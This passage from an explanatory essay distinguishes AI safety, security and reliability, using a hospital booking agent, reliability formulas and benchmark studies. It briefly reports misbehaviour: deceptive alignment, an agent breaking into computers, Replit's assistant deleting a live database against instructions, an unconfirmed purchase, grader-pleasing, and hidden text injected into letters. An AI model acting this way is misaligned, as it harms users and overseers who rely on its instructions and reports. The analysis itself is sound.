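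Lin and colleagues limit safety to unintended harm, as did some influential earlier definitions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect, including that of Amodei and colleagues. Lin and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks call for different tools and often different experts, so using "safety" for both makes it harder to direct research money and write good rules. They accept the wider sense in public debate and broad policy statements, but want the narrow one where people have to choose a safeguard.

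The fraud fits badly into this scheme. It isn't an accident, because the fraudster means to do harm. It isn't a security failure either, because the scheme's definition requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations. The scheme's main example of deliberate misuse is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a model's filters, but the fraudster has no filter to get past. His letters could count as a safety failure if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer, but then nearly all misuse would count and the definition would no longer be narrow. A defender could reply that the gap is harmless, because nobody calls a car unsafe when bank robbers escape in it, and police, banks and email providers already deal with fraud.

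The *International AI Safety Report* takes the other side. It already covered malicious use in 2025, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning wider effects on society such as those on jobs. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists scams and fraud under malicious use, so the deposit letters are a safety matter under this scheme. The report is broad partly because it collects evidence for policymakers, who need to know about fraud against citizens whether or not a machine malfunctioned. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reason is also practical. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without first asking whether the harm is of the proper kind.

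When "safety" is used in the wide sense, calling something a safety risk gives little guidance on what to do about it. Email scanners won't help with a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, and better testing won't stop fraud. But the report's division between malicious use and malfunctions restores much of the distinction that Lin and colleagues want. The two sides differ mainly about whether that distinction separates two kinds of safety risk or separates safety from something else.

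Khlaaf's approach includes misuse in safety without making safety cover everything. She rejects defining safety as the prevention of accidental failures, because safety engineers start from hazards, and she holds that a security threat can be a hazard. Applying her approach to the fraud starts with identifying the system that did the harm, which was the fraudster's combination of the model, a list of patients' addresses and a payment page. That system is dangerous when it works as he built it to, and only he is in a position to do the hazard analysis. The hospital's agent had no part in the fraud, although the hospital could warn its patients.

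The AI company can't tell a single fake deposit letter from a genuine one, but it may notice an account that writes thousands of them. If its safety team deals only with accidents and its security team only with attacks on the model, neither team is responsible for catching this misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, but see no legal way to require it.

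### Alignment and system safety

Many people who work on AI safety describe their aim as alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, notes that the word has several incompatible definitions. A common definition is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend. Since scientists don't know whether today's systems have coherent goals or values, much research has the simpler aim of making AI behave as intended.

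Khlaaf argues that alignment differs from safety in the older engineering sense. She regards alignment as a type of requirement, meaning a statement of what people want a system to do, whereas safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system meets its requirements. Her example is a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this and still cause a crash, so the matching safety requirement is that it must not cross into a lane if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve by more than two metres per second squared. McDermid and colleagues describe how car engineers mostly assumed for decades that a system working as intended was safe, before they came to study the safety of the intended function as a problem of its own.

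By this standard the booking agent that treats a blank as routine is aligned and unsafe. A defender of alignment could object that the IT staff intended sick patients to be seen first and expressed it badly, so an aligned agent would have questioned the instruction. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on whether "intended" refers to the instruction or to its purpose. An agent that acts on the purpose might rescue this patient, but it might also set aside instructions that were right, and the staff could no longer predict its behaviour by reading them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) divides safety work on AI into avoiding harm and keeping systems under human control, so that they do what users want. These two goals can conflict, since a model that writes the fraudster's letters is doing what its user wants.

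Even an agent that understood every purpose perfectly could be part of a dangerous system. If fifteen urgent letters arrive in a week when the clinics have ten urgent slots, five patients will wait however well the agent ranks them. A misaligned model, on the other hand, may be safe enough in a setting where it can do little damage. McDermid and colleagues summarise three kinds of argument that researchers have proposed for the safety of powerful models, of which only the third depends on alignment: the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome, existing controls would prevent one, or the model could cause one but is trustworthy.

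Alignment research deals with systems that may look for another way to reach a target when one is blocked, a danger that traditional safety engineers seldom had to consider. An AI agent might, for example, break into another organisation's computers to finish a task. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) brings this danger into traditional safety engineering by treating deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, as a hazardous event that needs a risk assessment like any other.

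They want developers to present the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and several AI developers now mention it in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly dropped the method's substance and use its name for arguments, made just before release, that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but that test is one step among many, and they trust the aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design.

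The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who don't yet know which design decisions would produce a trustworthy model and so have to rely heavily on tests afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence than on making safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence gathered over the system's whole life, and that his criticism applies to those written only to approve a decision already made, a practice safety engineers call "paper safety".

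The hospital can't examine how the AI company trained its model, so a safety case for the booking agent would be weak if it depended on the model's good intentions. The case could instead depend on things the hospital controls, such as which letters the agent may rank and who reads the others.

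## Reliability: keeping behaviour as expected

Before the hospital can decide which letters to leave to the agent, it needs to know how often the agent handles them correctly and whether it will keep doing so. Long before there were language models, engineers expressed this as R(t), the probability that a system works without a failure from its start until time t, under stated conditions.

### Failure rates

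The simplest case is a part with a constant failure rate λ (lambda), the fraction of working parts that fail per hour. Then:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose the server that holds the clinic calendar crashes once every 1,000 hours on average, so its crash rate λ is 0.001 per hour. Its chance of running for a 24-hour day without a crash is e^(−0.024), about 97.6%, and its chance for a 30-day month is e^(−0.72), about 49%. It has only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours, the average time between crashes (1/λ), without one.

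The formula applies when an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The same fraction of the surviving parts then fails each hour, as in radioactive decay. Real machines tend to fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when they wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but its failure rate depends on what it has to process. The weather station's program in the earlier example broke down at 23:00 every night and worked for the rest of the day. A faulty update can also change the failure rate suddenly.

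Reliability in this sense also differs from availability. A server that crashes about once an hour and restarts within a second is available 99.97% of the time, but it has practically no chance of getting through a day without a failure.

### Errors over many steps

An agent works when a letter arrives, so it makes more sense to count steps than hours. If a task has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of how the others turn out, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

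| Success per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

This formula is nearly the same as the server's. A step that succeeds 99% of the time fails on average once in a hundred tries, so a 100-step task is about as likely to succeed as the server is to run for 1,000 hours without failing.

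The booking agent takes about five steps per letter. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about ten of the day's two hundred letters would go wrong somewhere. At 99.9%, about one would.

The formula fits an observation by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents of that time seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than doing single steps. They could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

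In practice, though, steps are seldom independent. If 1% of all steps fail but every failure falls on the same few badly scanned letters, 99% of hundred-step tasks succeed, instead of 37%. The formula also underestimates success if the agent corrects some of its mistakes. An agent that repairs half of them has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step and completes about 61% of hundred-step tasks. But the formula overestimates success if later steps are harder, for example because the agent has to keep track of more material.

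Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

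The old remedy of running three copies and taking a vote works less well when the copies make the same mistakes. If an agent ranks 90% of letters correctly and its errors are independent, a majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time. If it misjudges the same letters in every run, the majority is still right only 90% of the time.

### Expected by whom?

To count failures, the hospital needs to know what correct behaviour is. It can compare the agent's behaviour with the written specification, the designers' intentions or users' expectations, and the results may differ.

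Suppose the standing instructions tell the agent to book each patient into the earliest free slot with the right specialist. On Monday afternoon someone cancels an appointment for 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent gives the slot to a woman whose referral has just come in and posts her a letter with the date, which arrives on Wednesday. The agent has followed the rule exactly, but the IT staff wrote it to shorten the waiting list and keep the clinics full, and this booking did neither. The patient expected somebody to ask which days she could manage. Booking her for the following week would have broken the rule but served the staff's purpose, and she still might not have been able to come.

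A tester will usually prefer the written specification, because a program can check it without asking anyone. But people make mistakes in specifications for tests too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on several tests, including τ-bench, in which an agent plays an airline's customer service desk. Other researchers had already found that 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents, and nearly all of them also looked more predictable. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident about it seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

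Users often expect more than an automatic check can test. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which ranked highest on the institute's own index of AI capabilities.

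A system can also learn to satisfy its graders at the user's expense. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression in the days after the release, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative.

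### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and predictability

Even when everyone agrees on the right answer, an accuracy figure leaves out much of what the hospital needs to know. Accuracy is how often the agent is right. Consistency is whether it responds the same way when given the same letter again, robustness is whether it still works after changes that should make no difference, and predictability is whether anyone can tell which cases it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues designed measures of consistency, robustness and predictability that are meant to be independent of accuracy.

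One way to measure an agent's consistency is to run each task several times and take the share of runs that succeed, p̂. The task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each rank the same five letters five times. One always gets the same three letters right and the other two wrong. The other gets every letter right in three runs out of five. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A hospital could work with the first agent once staff knew which kinds of letter not to give it. An agent that is always wrong would also score 1, so consistency is worth little by itself.

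The consistency score can fall when a model improves. If a model goes from never completing a task to completing it three times in five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Average consistency may therefore be improving slowly partly because models are beginning to solve tasks they previously couldn't.

Rabanser and colleagues also check whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time and whether its costs vary. If the agent handles every letter differently, an auditor will find it harder to work out why a patient waited.

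They measure robustness by dividing accuracy under disturbance by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. The disturbances include tools that time out, data in a different format and instructions reworded without a change in meaning. For the hospital, a disturbance might be a surgery changing its letter template, or a new doctor writing "query malignancy" where colleagues write "possible cancer".

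To measure predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is. An agent is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every letter and ranks 90% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. About twenty of its two hundred daily rankings would be wrong, and its confidence scores wouldn't help a nurse find them.

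Rabanser and colleagues combine calibration and discrimination in one number based on the Brier score. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The agent that is useless to the nurse would score 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91. Because an agent can score this high with poor discrimination, the hospital would do better to check discrimination separately.

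They treat safety as a fourth dimension of reliability, meaning only how often an agent breaks set rules and how much damage this does. They keep it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also leave out deliberate attacks.

### Two years of model releases

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench tasks and the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons in several steps. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Where they could, they set the models' temperature, which controls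 randomness, to zero. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the supplier's servers, so the hospital couldn't remove it by changing a setting.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The models often failed to repeat a success, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well, but many still stumbled when an instruction was reworded, which people find easier to handle. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

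The headline result slightly understates progress. Agents also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but safety isn't part of the overall score. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores could hardly rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks with one agent design for each, that a language model judged the safety violations, and that another group might reasonably choose and combine the measures differently. The low consistency is harder to dismiss, because simply comparing runs shows that an agent solved a task on one run and failed it on the next.

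Newer models still show the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. This figure can't be converted into ordinary accuracy, which would be 62.5% if the model got the remaining questions wrong every time and 92.5% if it got them right four times out of five. Running the model again when an answer looks odd would be more likely to help in the second case.

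### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how an agent's success depends on the length of the task. It gives the agent a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the human's.

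GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and put its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours. Technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Someone who wants either model to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, therefore has to give it tasks no more than a quarter as long.

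This gap is also larger than the pⁿ formula predicts. If errors came at a constant rate per hour of human work, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. It is about 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and at least four times as long for Mythos Preview. The success rate therefore falls more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would imply, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others of the same length. Part of the difference comes from the shape of the curve METR chose.

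A hospital would probably want more than 80% reliability. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is within that range, so it is a rough estimate, and the half-minute figure is even less certain.

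Estimates for long tasks are weak for a different reason. Only 31 of METR's tasks take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of them; the other times are estimates (METR, 2026). METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would change the speed at which they double by less than 10%. Such an error would shift both of a model's horizons by about the same factor, so the ratio between them is more trustworthy than either figure.

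Outside benchmarks, the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the pⁿ formula, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, so the 46% would have fallen to about 21%. Success rates varied much more by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

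Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's charts badly mislead people about real work. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, which required him to decide whose expectations counted. Some of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people new to the job, and as Naam mentions, an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. At that rate, the four hours for Mythos Preview would shrink to 24 minutes, not far from his figure for OpenAI. Naam, however, compares OpenAI's data with estimates for newer models and finds a 33-fold gap.

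METR has since made its tests harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Ranking a referral letter also takes judgment, and the hospital may learn only months later whether the ranking was right.

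### Why a reliable system can be dangerous

Making a system more reliable doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) writes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that, contrary to a common assumption, accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as their designers specified.

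One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during descent, the normal movement of the legs could briefly trigger the touchdown sensors. The software was designed to shut down the engines after touchdown, and investigators concluded that it had most probably treated this false signal as a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still in the air. No component had failed, so more reliable sensors or software that followed its instructions more closely would not have saved the craft. Engineers in the process industries have drawn the same lesson, and Mostia notes in *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety* that many accidents happen without any component failing.

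A system can also be unreliable without being unsafe. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is an unreliable detector, but it will also go off in a fire. A reactor program that shuts down the plant whenever the program stalls is unreliable in the same harmless way.

The booking agent's reliability can make it dangerous. It always follows the instruction about letters with a blank urgency field, so about twenty seriously ill patients a year wait too long. If it ignored that instruction at random half the time and judged those letters correctly from their contents, it would be less reliable by the written specification, but about ten of those patients would be seen sooner. Making it follow the instruction more consistently would delay more patients until someone corrected the instruction.

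The agent can also be unreliable but fairly safe. Suppose it fails to rank every third letter and passes it to the nurse. It saves less work than hoped, but it gives no wrong rankings on those letters. The nurse would have about 67 letters a day, which would take her nearly three hours at two and a half minutes each. Patients come to no harm if she has the time, but otherwise the letters pile up and patients wait, so a shortage of staff turns the agent's unreliability into a safety problem.

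Reliability and safety differ most in systems that can stop without hurting anyone. A reactor that often shuts down is unreliable but can still be safe, and a smoke alarm that cooking sets off every morning still protects people until its owner removes the battery. An aeroplane can't safely stop in flight, and cancer referrals can't safely stop for long, so reliability failures in these systems can harm people.

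### Unreliability as a source of harm

Many reliability engineers accept Leveson's point but still think that safety depends mostly on reliability in practice. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* gives the view of a reliability engineer with more than thirty years' experience, who agrees that an operation can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but holds that a reliable operation is inherently safer than an unreliable one. This doesn't contradict Leveson, since reliability and safety can occur together most of the time without either guaranteeing the other.

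The case is stronger for today's AI agents than for Leveson's spacecraft and chemical plants. Rabanser and colleagues begin with Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database against its instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking the user to confirm. Both agents broke sound rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, an ordinary mistake that costs somebody money. Rabanser and colleagues also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

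This evidence supports the reply only in part. The incidents are not a representative sample of AI harm. The survey measures what people worry about, and people notice a chatbot's wrong answer more easily than a bias that appears only across thousands of rankings. A more reliable model would also help the fraudster in the earlier example. But where the instructions are good and the user means well, most of the remaining harm must come from the system not doing what it should.

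The harm an error causes also depends on whether somebody checks the work first. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person. The researchers recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to real use, with stricter requirements for agents that work alone.

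The hospital can tolerate some of the booking agent's errors but not others. The clerk checks the new appointments every day, so an occasional double booking is acceptable. Nobody rereads the letters, so an error in the ranking reaches the patient uncorrected.

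## Two ways to draw the line, and where reliability fits

A wrong ranking can come from an inconsistent model, a badly written instruction or hidden text in the letter. The patient waits equally long in each case, but the hospital needs to know the cause to decide who should fix it. Writers separate safety from security in two ways: some ask whether the harm enters or leaves the system, and others ask whether anyone caused it intentionally.

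### Direction and intent

Boehm's short definition follows the direction rule, with security covering harm that comes into the system and safety covering harm that goes out of it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, includes the system's assets and mission among the things security protects. Including the mission matters for the hospital because an attacker who stops the agent from booking has harmed the hospital even if every file is intact.

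The rule doesn't cover harm that doesn't cross the boundary in either direction, such as an agent deleting its own calendar entries by mistake. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) addresses this case by treating damage that a system does to itself as a safety matter.

Lin and colleagues instead sort by intent, putting unintended harm under safety and attacks under security. They define a safe system as one that avoids unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. *The Four Types of Safety Related Requirements* (2013), a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, applies the intent rule more strictly. In the slides, safety engineers and security engineers protect the same assets and differ only in whether the harm they guard against is accidental or malicious, so the direction of the harm doesn't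 matter.

Lin and colleagues compare an AI system to a building. Safety is like the sprinklers and the structural engineering that keeps the building standing in a storm. Security is like the locks, staff badges and checks on the building contractors. A building needs both, since a bank vault is useless if its foundations give way and burglars can walk into a solid house that has no locks. The two also depend on each other, since somebody can sabotage the sprinklers.

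The analogy conflicts with the direction rule. A storm and a burglar both reach the building from outside, so the rule makes both security matters, but Lin and colleagues put the storm under safety. Their message example has the same problem, because line noise and an eavesdropper both alter the message from outside.

*Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety engineering methods, describes protection in general as keeping an asset from an undesired event that somebody or something causes. For security, the asset is typically information, the event is unauthorised access and the cause is an attacker. For safety, the asset is people, animals or the environment, the event is injury or damage, and the cause is the system. This helps to explain the conflict, because the direction rule classifies a risk by its asset and the intent rule classifies it by its cause. The rules agree when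 attackers go after data or systems injure people by accident, but they conflict when an attacker wants to injure people or a burst pipe destroys data.

Each rule also has a practical weakness. Suppose five hundred copies of the same referral letter arrive in one morning. They could come from a fault in a surgery's software or from someone trying to jam the inbox, and the IT staff have to act before they know which. The direction rule makes this a security matter because something outside is disrupting the system, but the staff can't apply the intent rule until they know the cause. Sometimes intent remains unclear even after an investigation. Qi and colleagues mention ordinary users who feed an AI provocative material out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

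The right repair depends on intent, though. If the surgery's software was at fault, a program that discards identical letters would solve the problem for good, but an attacker would get around it by changing one word in each copy.

A problem with the direction rule is that its classifications depend on where the system boundary is drawn. If the hospital moves its calendar to another company's servers and decides that the calendar is no longer part of the system, the agent's accidental deletions become harm to the outside world, and the same event now counts as a safety failure.

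Qi and colleagues avoid choosing between the rules by treating what people want to protect and what kind of threat they expect as separate dimensions. Their framework also has a dimension for how engineers frame the problem and another for who governs it and bears liability. Under this framework, a jailbreak can be a security failure even when little harm follows. Critics of jailbreak research point out that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken chatbot gives are often naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the model's restrictions are themselves something to protect, and that the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model.

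### The SEMA grid

Engineers who protect power stations and telephone networks ran into the same confusion well before the arguments about AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed the existing definitions of safety and security and proposed a way to show how they differ. SEMA crosses the two distinctions, system against environment and malicious against accidental. The researchers used it to map how people working on the power grid, in nuclear generation and in telecommunications define the two words, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

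The hospital can build a similar grid for its own risks. A harm can start inside or outside the system, and it can take effect inside or outside. A harm that starts and takes effect outside doesn't involve the agent. That leaves three paths, each of which can be accidental or deliberate.

| Path of the harm | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| From outside into the system | A burst pipe floods the server that holds the calendar | A thief copies the standing instructions |
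| From the system to the outside | The agent treats a blank urgency field as routine, and a patient waits five months | An employee has the agent cancel the appointments of a patient he dislikes |
| Within the system | The agent deletes its own bookings | An employee wipes the calendar |

The direction rule sorts the cases in this grid by row and can't classify the bottom row. The intent rule sorts them by column. In the top two rows, both rules class the thief as a security matter and the blank field as a safety matter. The flood is a security matter by direction but a safety matter by intent, and the vindictive employee is a safety matter by direction but a security matter by intent.

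Many working definitions mix the two rules. Li and Hankin's paper on industrial control systems, *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (2015), summarises SEMA as treating safety as a matter of accidents that may damage the environment, and security as a matter of malicious attacks that may harm the system or the environment. Kriaa's thesis, *Joint Safety and Security Modeling for Risk Assessment in Cyber Physical Systems* (2016), written at the French electricity company EDF, uses nearly the same pair. This mixture puts all the deliberate harms in the grid under security and the blank field under safety, but leaves the flood and the deleted bookings in neither category.

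Reliability covers part of this gap. An agent that deletes its own bookings fails to do what people expect, so the deletion is a reliability failure. The flood is a reliability failure only if the server was specified to keep working while standing in water, and most servers are not.

### Languages and sectors

The sectors that Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet compared disagreed about what "safety" and "security" mean, but they had both words. German, like Spanish, has only one word for the two, "Sicherheit". Even in English, the definitions can overlap. Spiekermann quotes Wikipedia, which described security as resistance to, or protection from, harm and safety as being protected against harm.

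The Chinese word "anquan" also covers both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* proposes keeping it for the functional safety of machines and using "anbao" for the security of information and networks. This goes against established usage, so for some time Chinese readers will still have to work out the meaning of "anquan" from context.

French industries use the words "sûreté" and "sécurité" in opposite ways. According to IRSN, France's former institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, the country's environmental code defines "sûreté" for nuclear installations as the measures taken to prevent accidents or limit their effects. In the nuclear sector, "sécurité" refers to malicious acts. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Vulnerability analysis methods in the nuclear and dangerous goods transport sectors*, an entry in a French technical encyclopedia, notes that other industries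 do the reverse. The entry's English version translates "sécurité" as "safety", so it defines "nuclear safety" as preventing the malicious use of nuclear substances.

French computer scientists often call both safety and security "sécurité" and add a qualifier, "innocuité" (harmlessness) for safety or "confidentialité" for security. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) distinguishes the two by whether a person intended harm, and notes that confidentiality is only one of the concerns of security. A French supplier who promises the hospital an agent with "sécurité" could therefore mean any of three things, so the contract would have to name the kind of harm.

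### Eight combinations

Even people who agree on the definitions can't sort every risk into exactly one of the three categories, because each category is based on a different question. Safety depends on who suffers, security on whether there is an adversary, and reliability on whether the system behaved as expected. The answers can occur in any of eight combinations.

The hospital can find an example of each. In the table, "as instructed" means that the agent did what its written instructions ask.

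| Who suffers | Adversary | As instructed | Example | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People outside | Yes | No | Hidden white text makes the agent rank a minor complaint as urgent, and a sicker patient loses the slot | Safety, security, reliability |
| People outside | Yes | Yes | A patient forges a whole letter with invented symptoms, the agent ranks it urgent, and a sicker patient loses the slot | Safety, security |
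| People outside | No | No | The agent ranks the same serious letter urgent on Monday and routine on Thursday, and only the Thursday booking is kept | Safety, reliability |
| People outside | No | Yes | The agent treats a blank urgency field as routine, and a patient waits five months | Safety |
| Only the hospital | Yes | No | Junk letters jam the agent, and the clerk books that day's patients by hand | Security, reliability |
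| Only the hospital | Yes | Yes | A software company copies the standing instructions from a stolen laptop | Security |
| Only the hospital | No | No | The agent ranks every letter three times instead of once and triples the bill | Reliability |
| Only the hospital | No | Yes | The agent does everything asked of it but costs more than the clerks it replaced | None |

Of the eight combinations, only three fall into a single category, while three fall into two, one falls into all three, and one falls into none.

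The forged letter fits awkwardly under security. Nobody has tampered with the agent, and the trick would have worked just as well on a human clerk. It counts as a security problem because somebody intended to deceive, and a false letter can be seen as an attack on the system's data. But most software security measures wouldn't help. The hospital would do better to check with the surgery that the letter is genuine.

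The last combination falls under none of the three categories. An agent that works well but costs too much is a bad purchase. If the hospital had included a budget in the instructions, the overspending would have violated them, and the same loss would have been a reliability failure.

Other rows also change if "expected" means what patients expect. Patients expect the hospital to take warning signs of cancer seriously whether or not the doctor has filled in the urgency field. By their standard, the agent that treats a blank field as routine has failed to behave as expected, so its mistake belongs to reliability as well as safety. Almost any serious harm to patients is unexpected to them, so by their standard hardly any risk would belong to safety alone.

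The hospital could put each risk in one category by asking the questions in a fixed order. A risk would count as security if there is an adversary, otherwise as safety if people outside suffer, and otherwise as reliability if the agent departed from its instructions. Security would then get four of the combinations of answers, safety two and reliability one. This would conveniently give each of these risks a single owner, but the security team would own two kinds of risk in which patients suffer, and it might know very little about how long a patient with a given illness can wait.

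The intent rule comes closest to separating safety cleanly from security, since a harm is usually either intended or not. But reliability can't be a third category under this rule, because an agent can depart from its instructions with or without an attacker.

### Putting one category inside another

Some writers deal with the overlap by making one category contain the others. The table shows how each arrangement requires a broader definition of the containing category. Security fits inside safety, as it largely does for Hendrycks and his co-authors, only if every security risk is also a safety risk. The junk letters and the stolen laptop are counterexamples unless "safety" also covers the hospital's own losses. Safety fits inside security only if every harm involves an adversary. The blank urgency field doesn't involve one, so "security" would have to mean protection from harm of any kind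 to include it.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, treats reliability as the broad category that includes safety and security. It defines AI reliability as consistently following rules of behaviour in varied circumstances, and uses a grid with the rules as rows and the circumstances as columns. The five rows are functionality (doing the job and following the law and the operator's instructions), data protection (for private and company information), product safety, frontier safety (covering help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks) and psychosocial limits. The two columns are "correctness", which means obeying the rules while following normal instructions, and "security", which means obeying them when someone maliciously tries to make the system break them.

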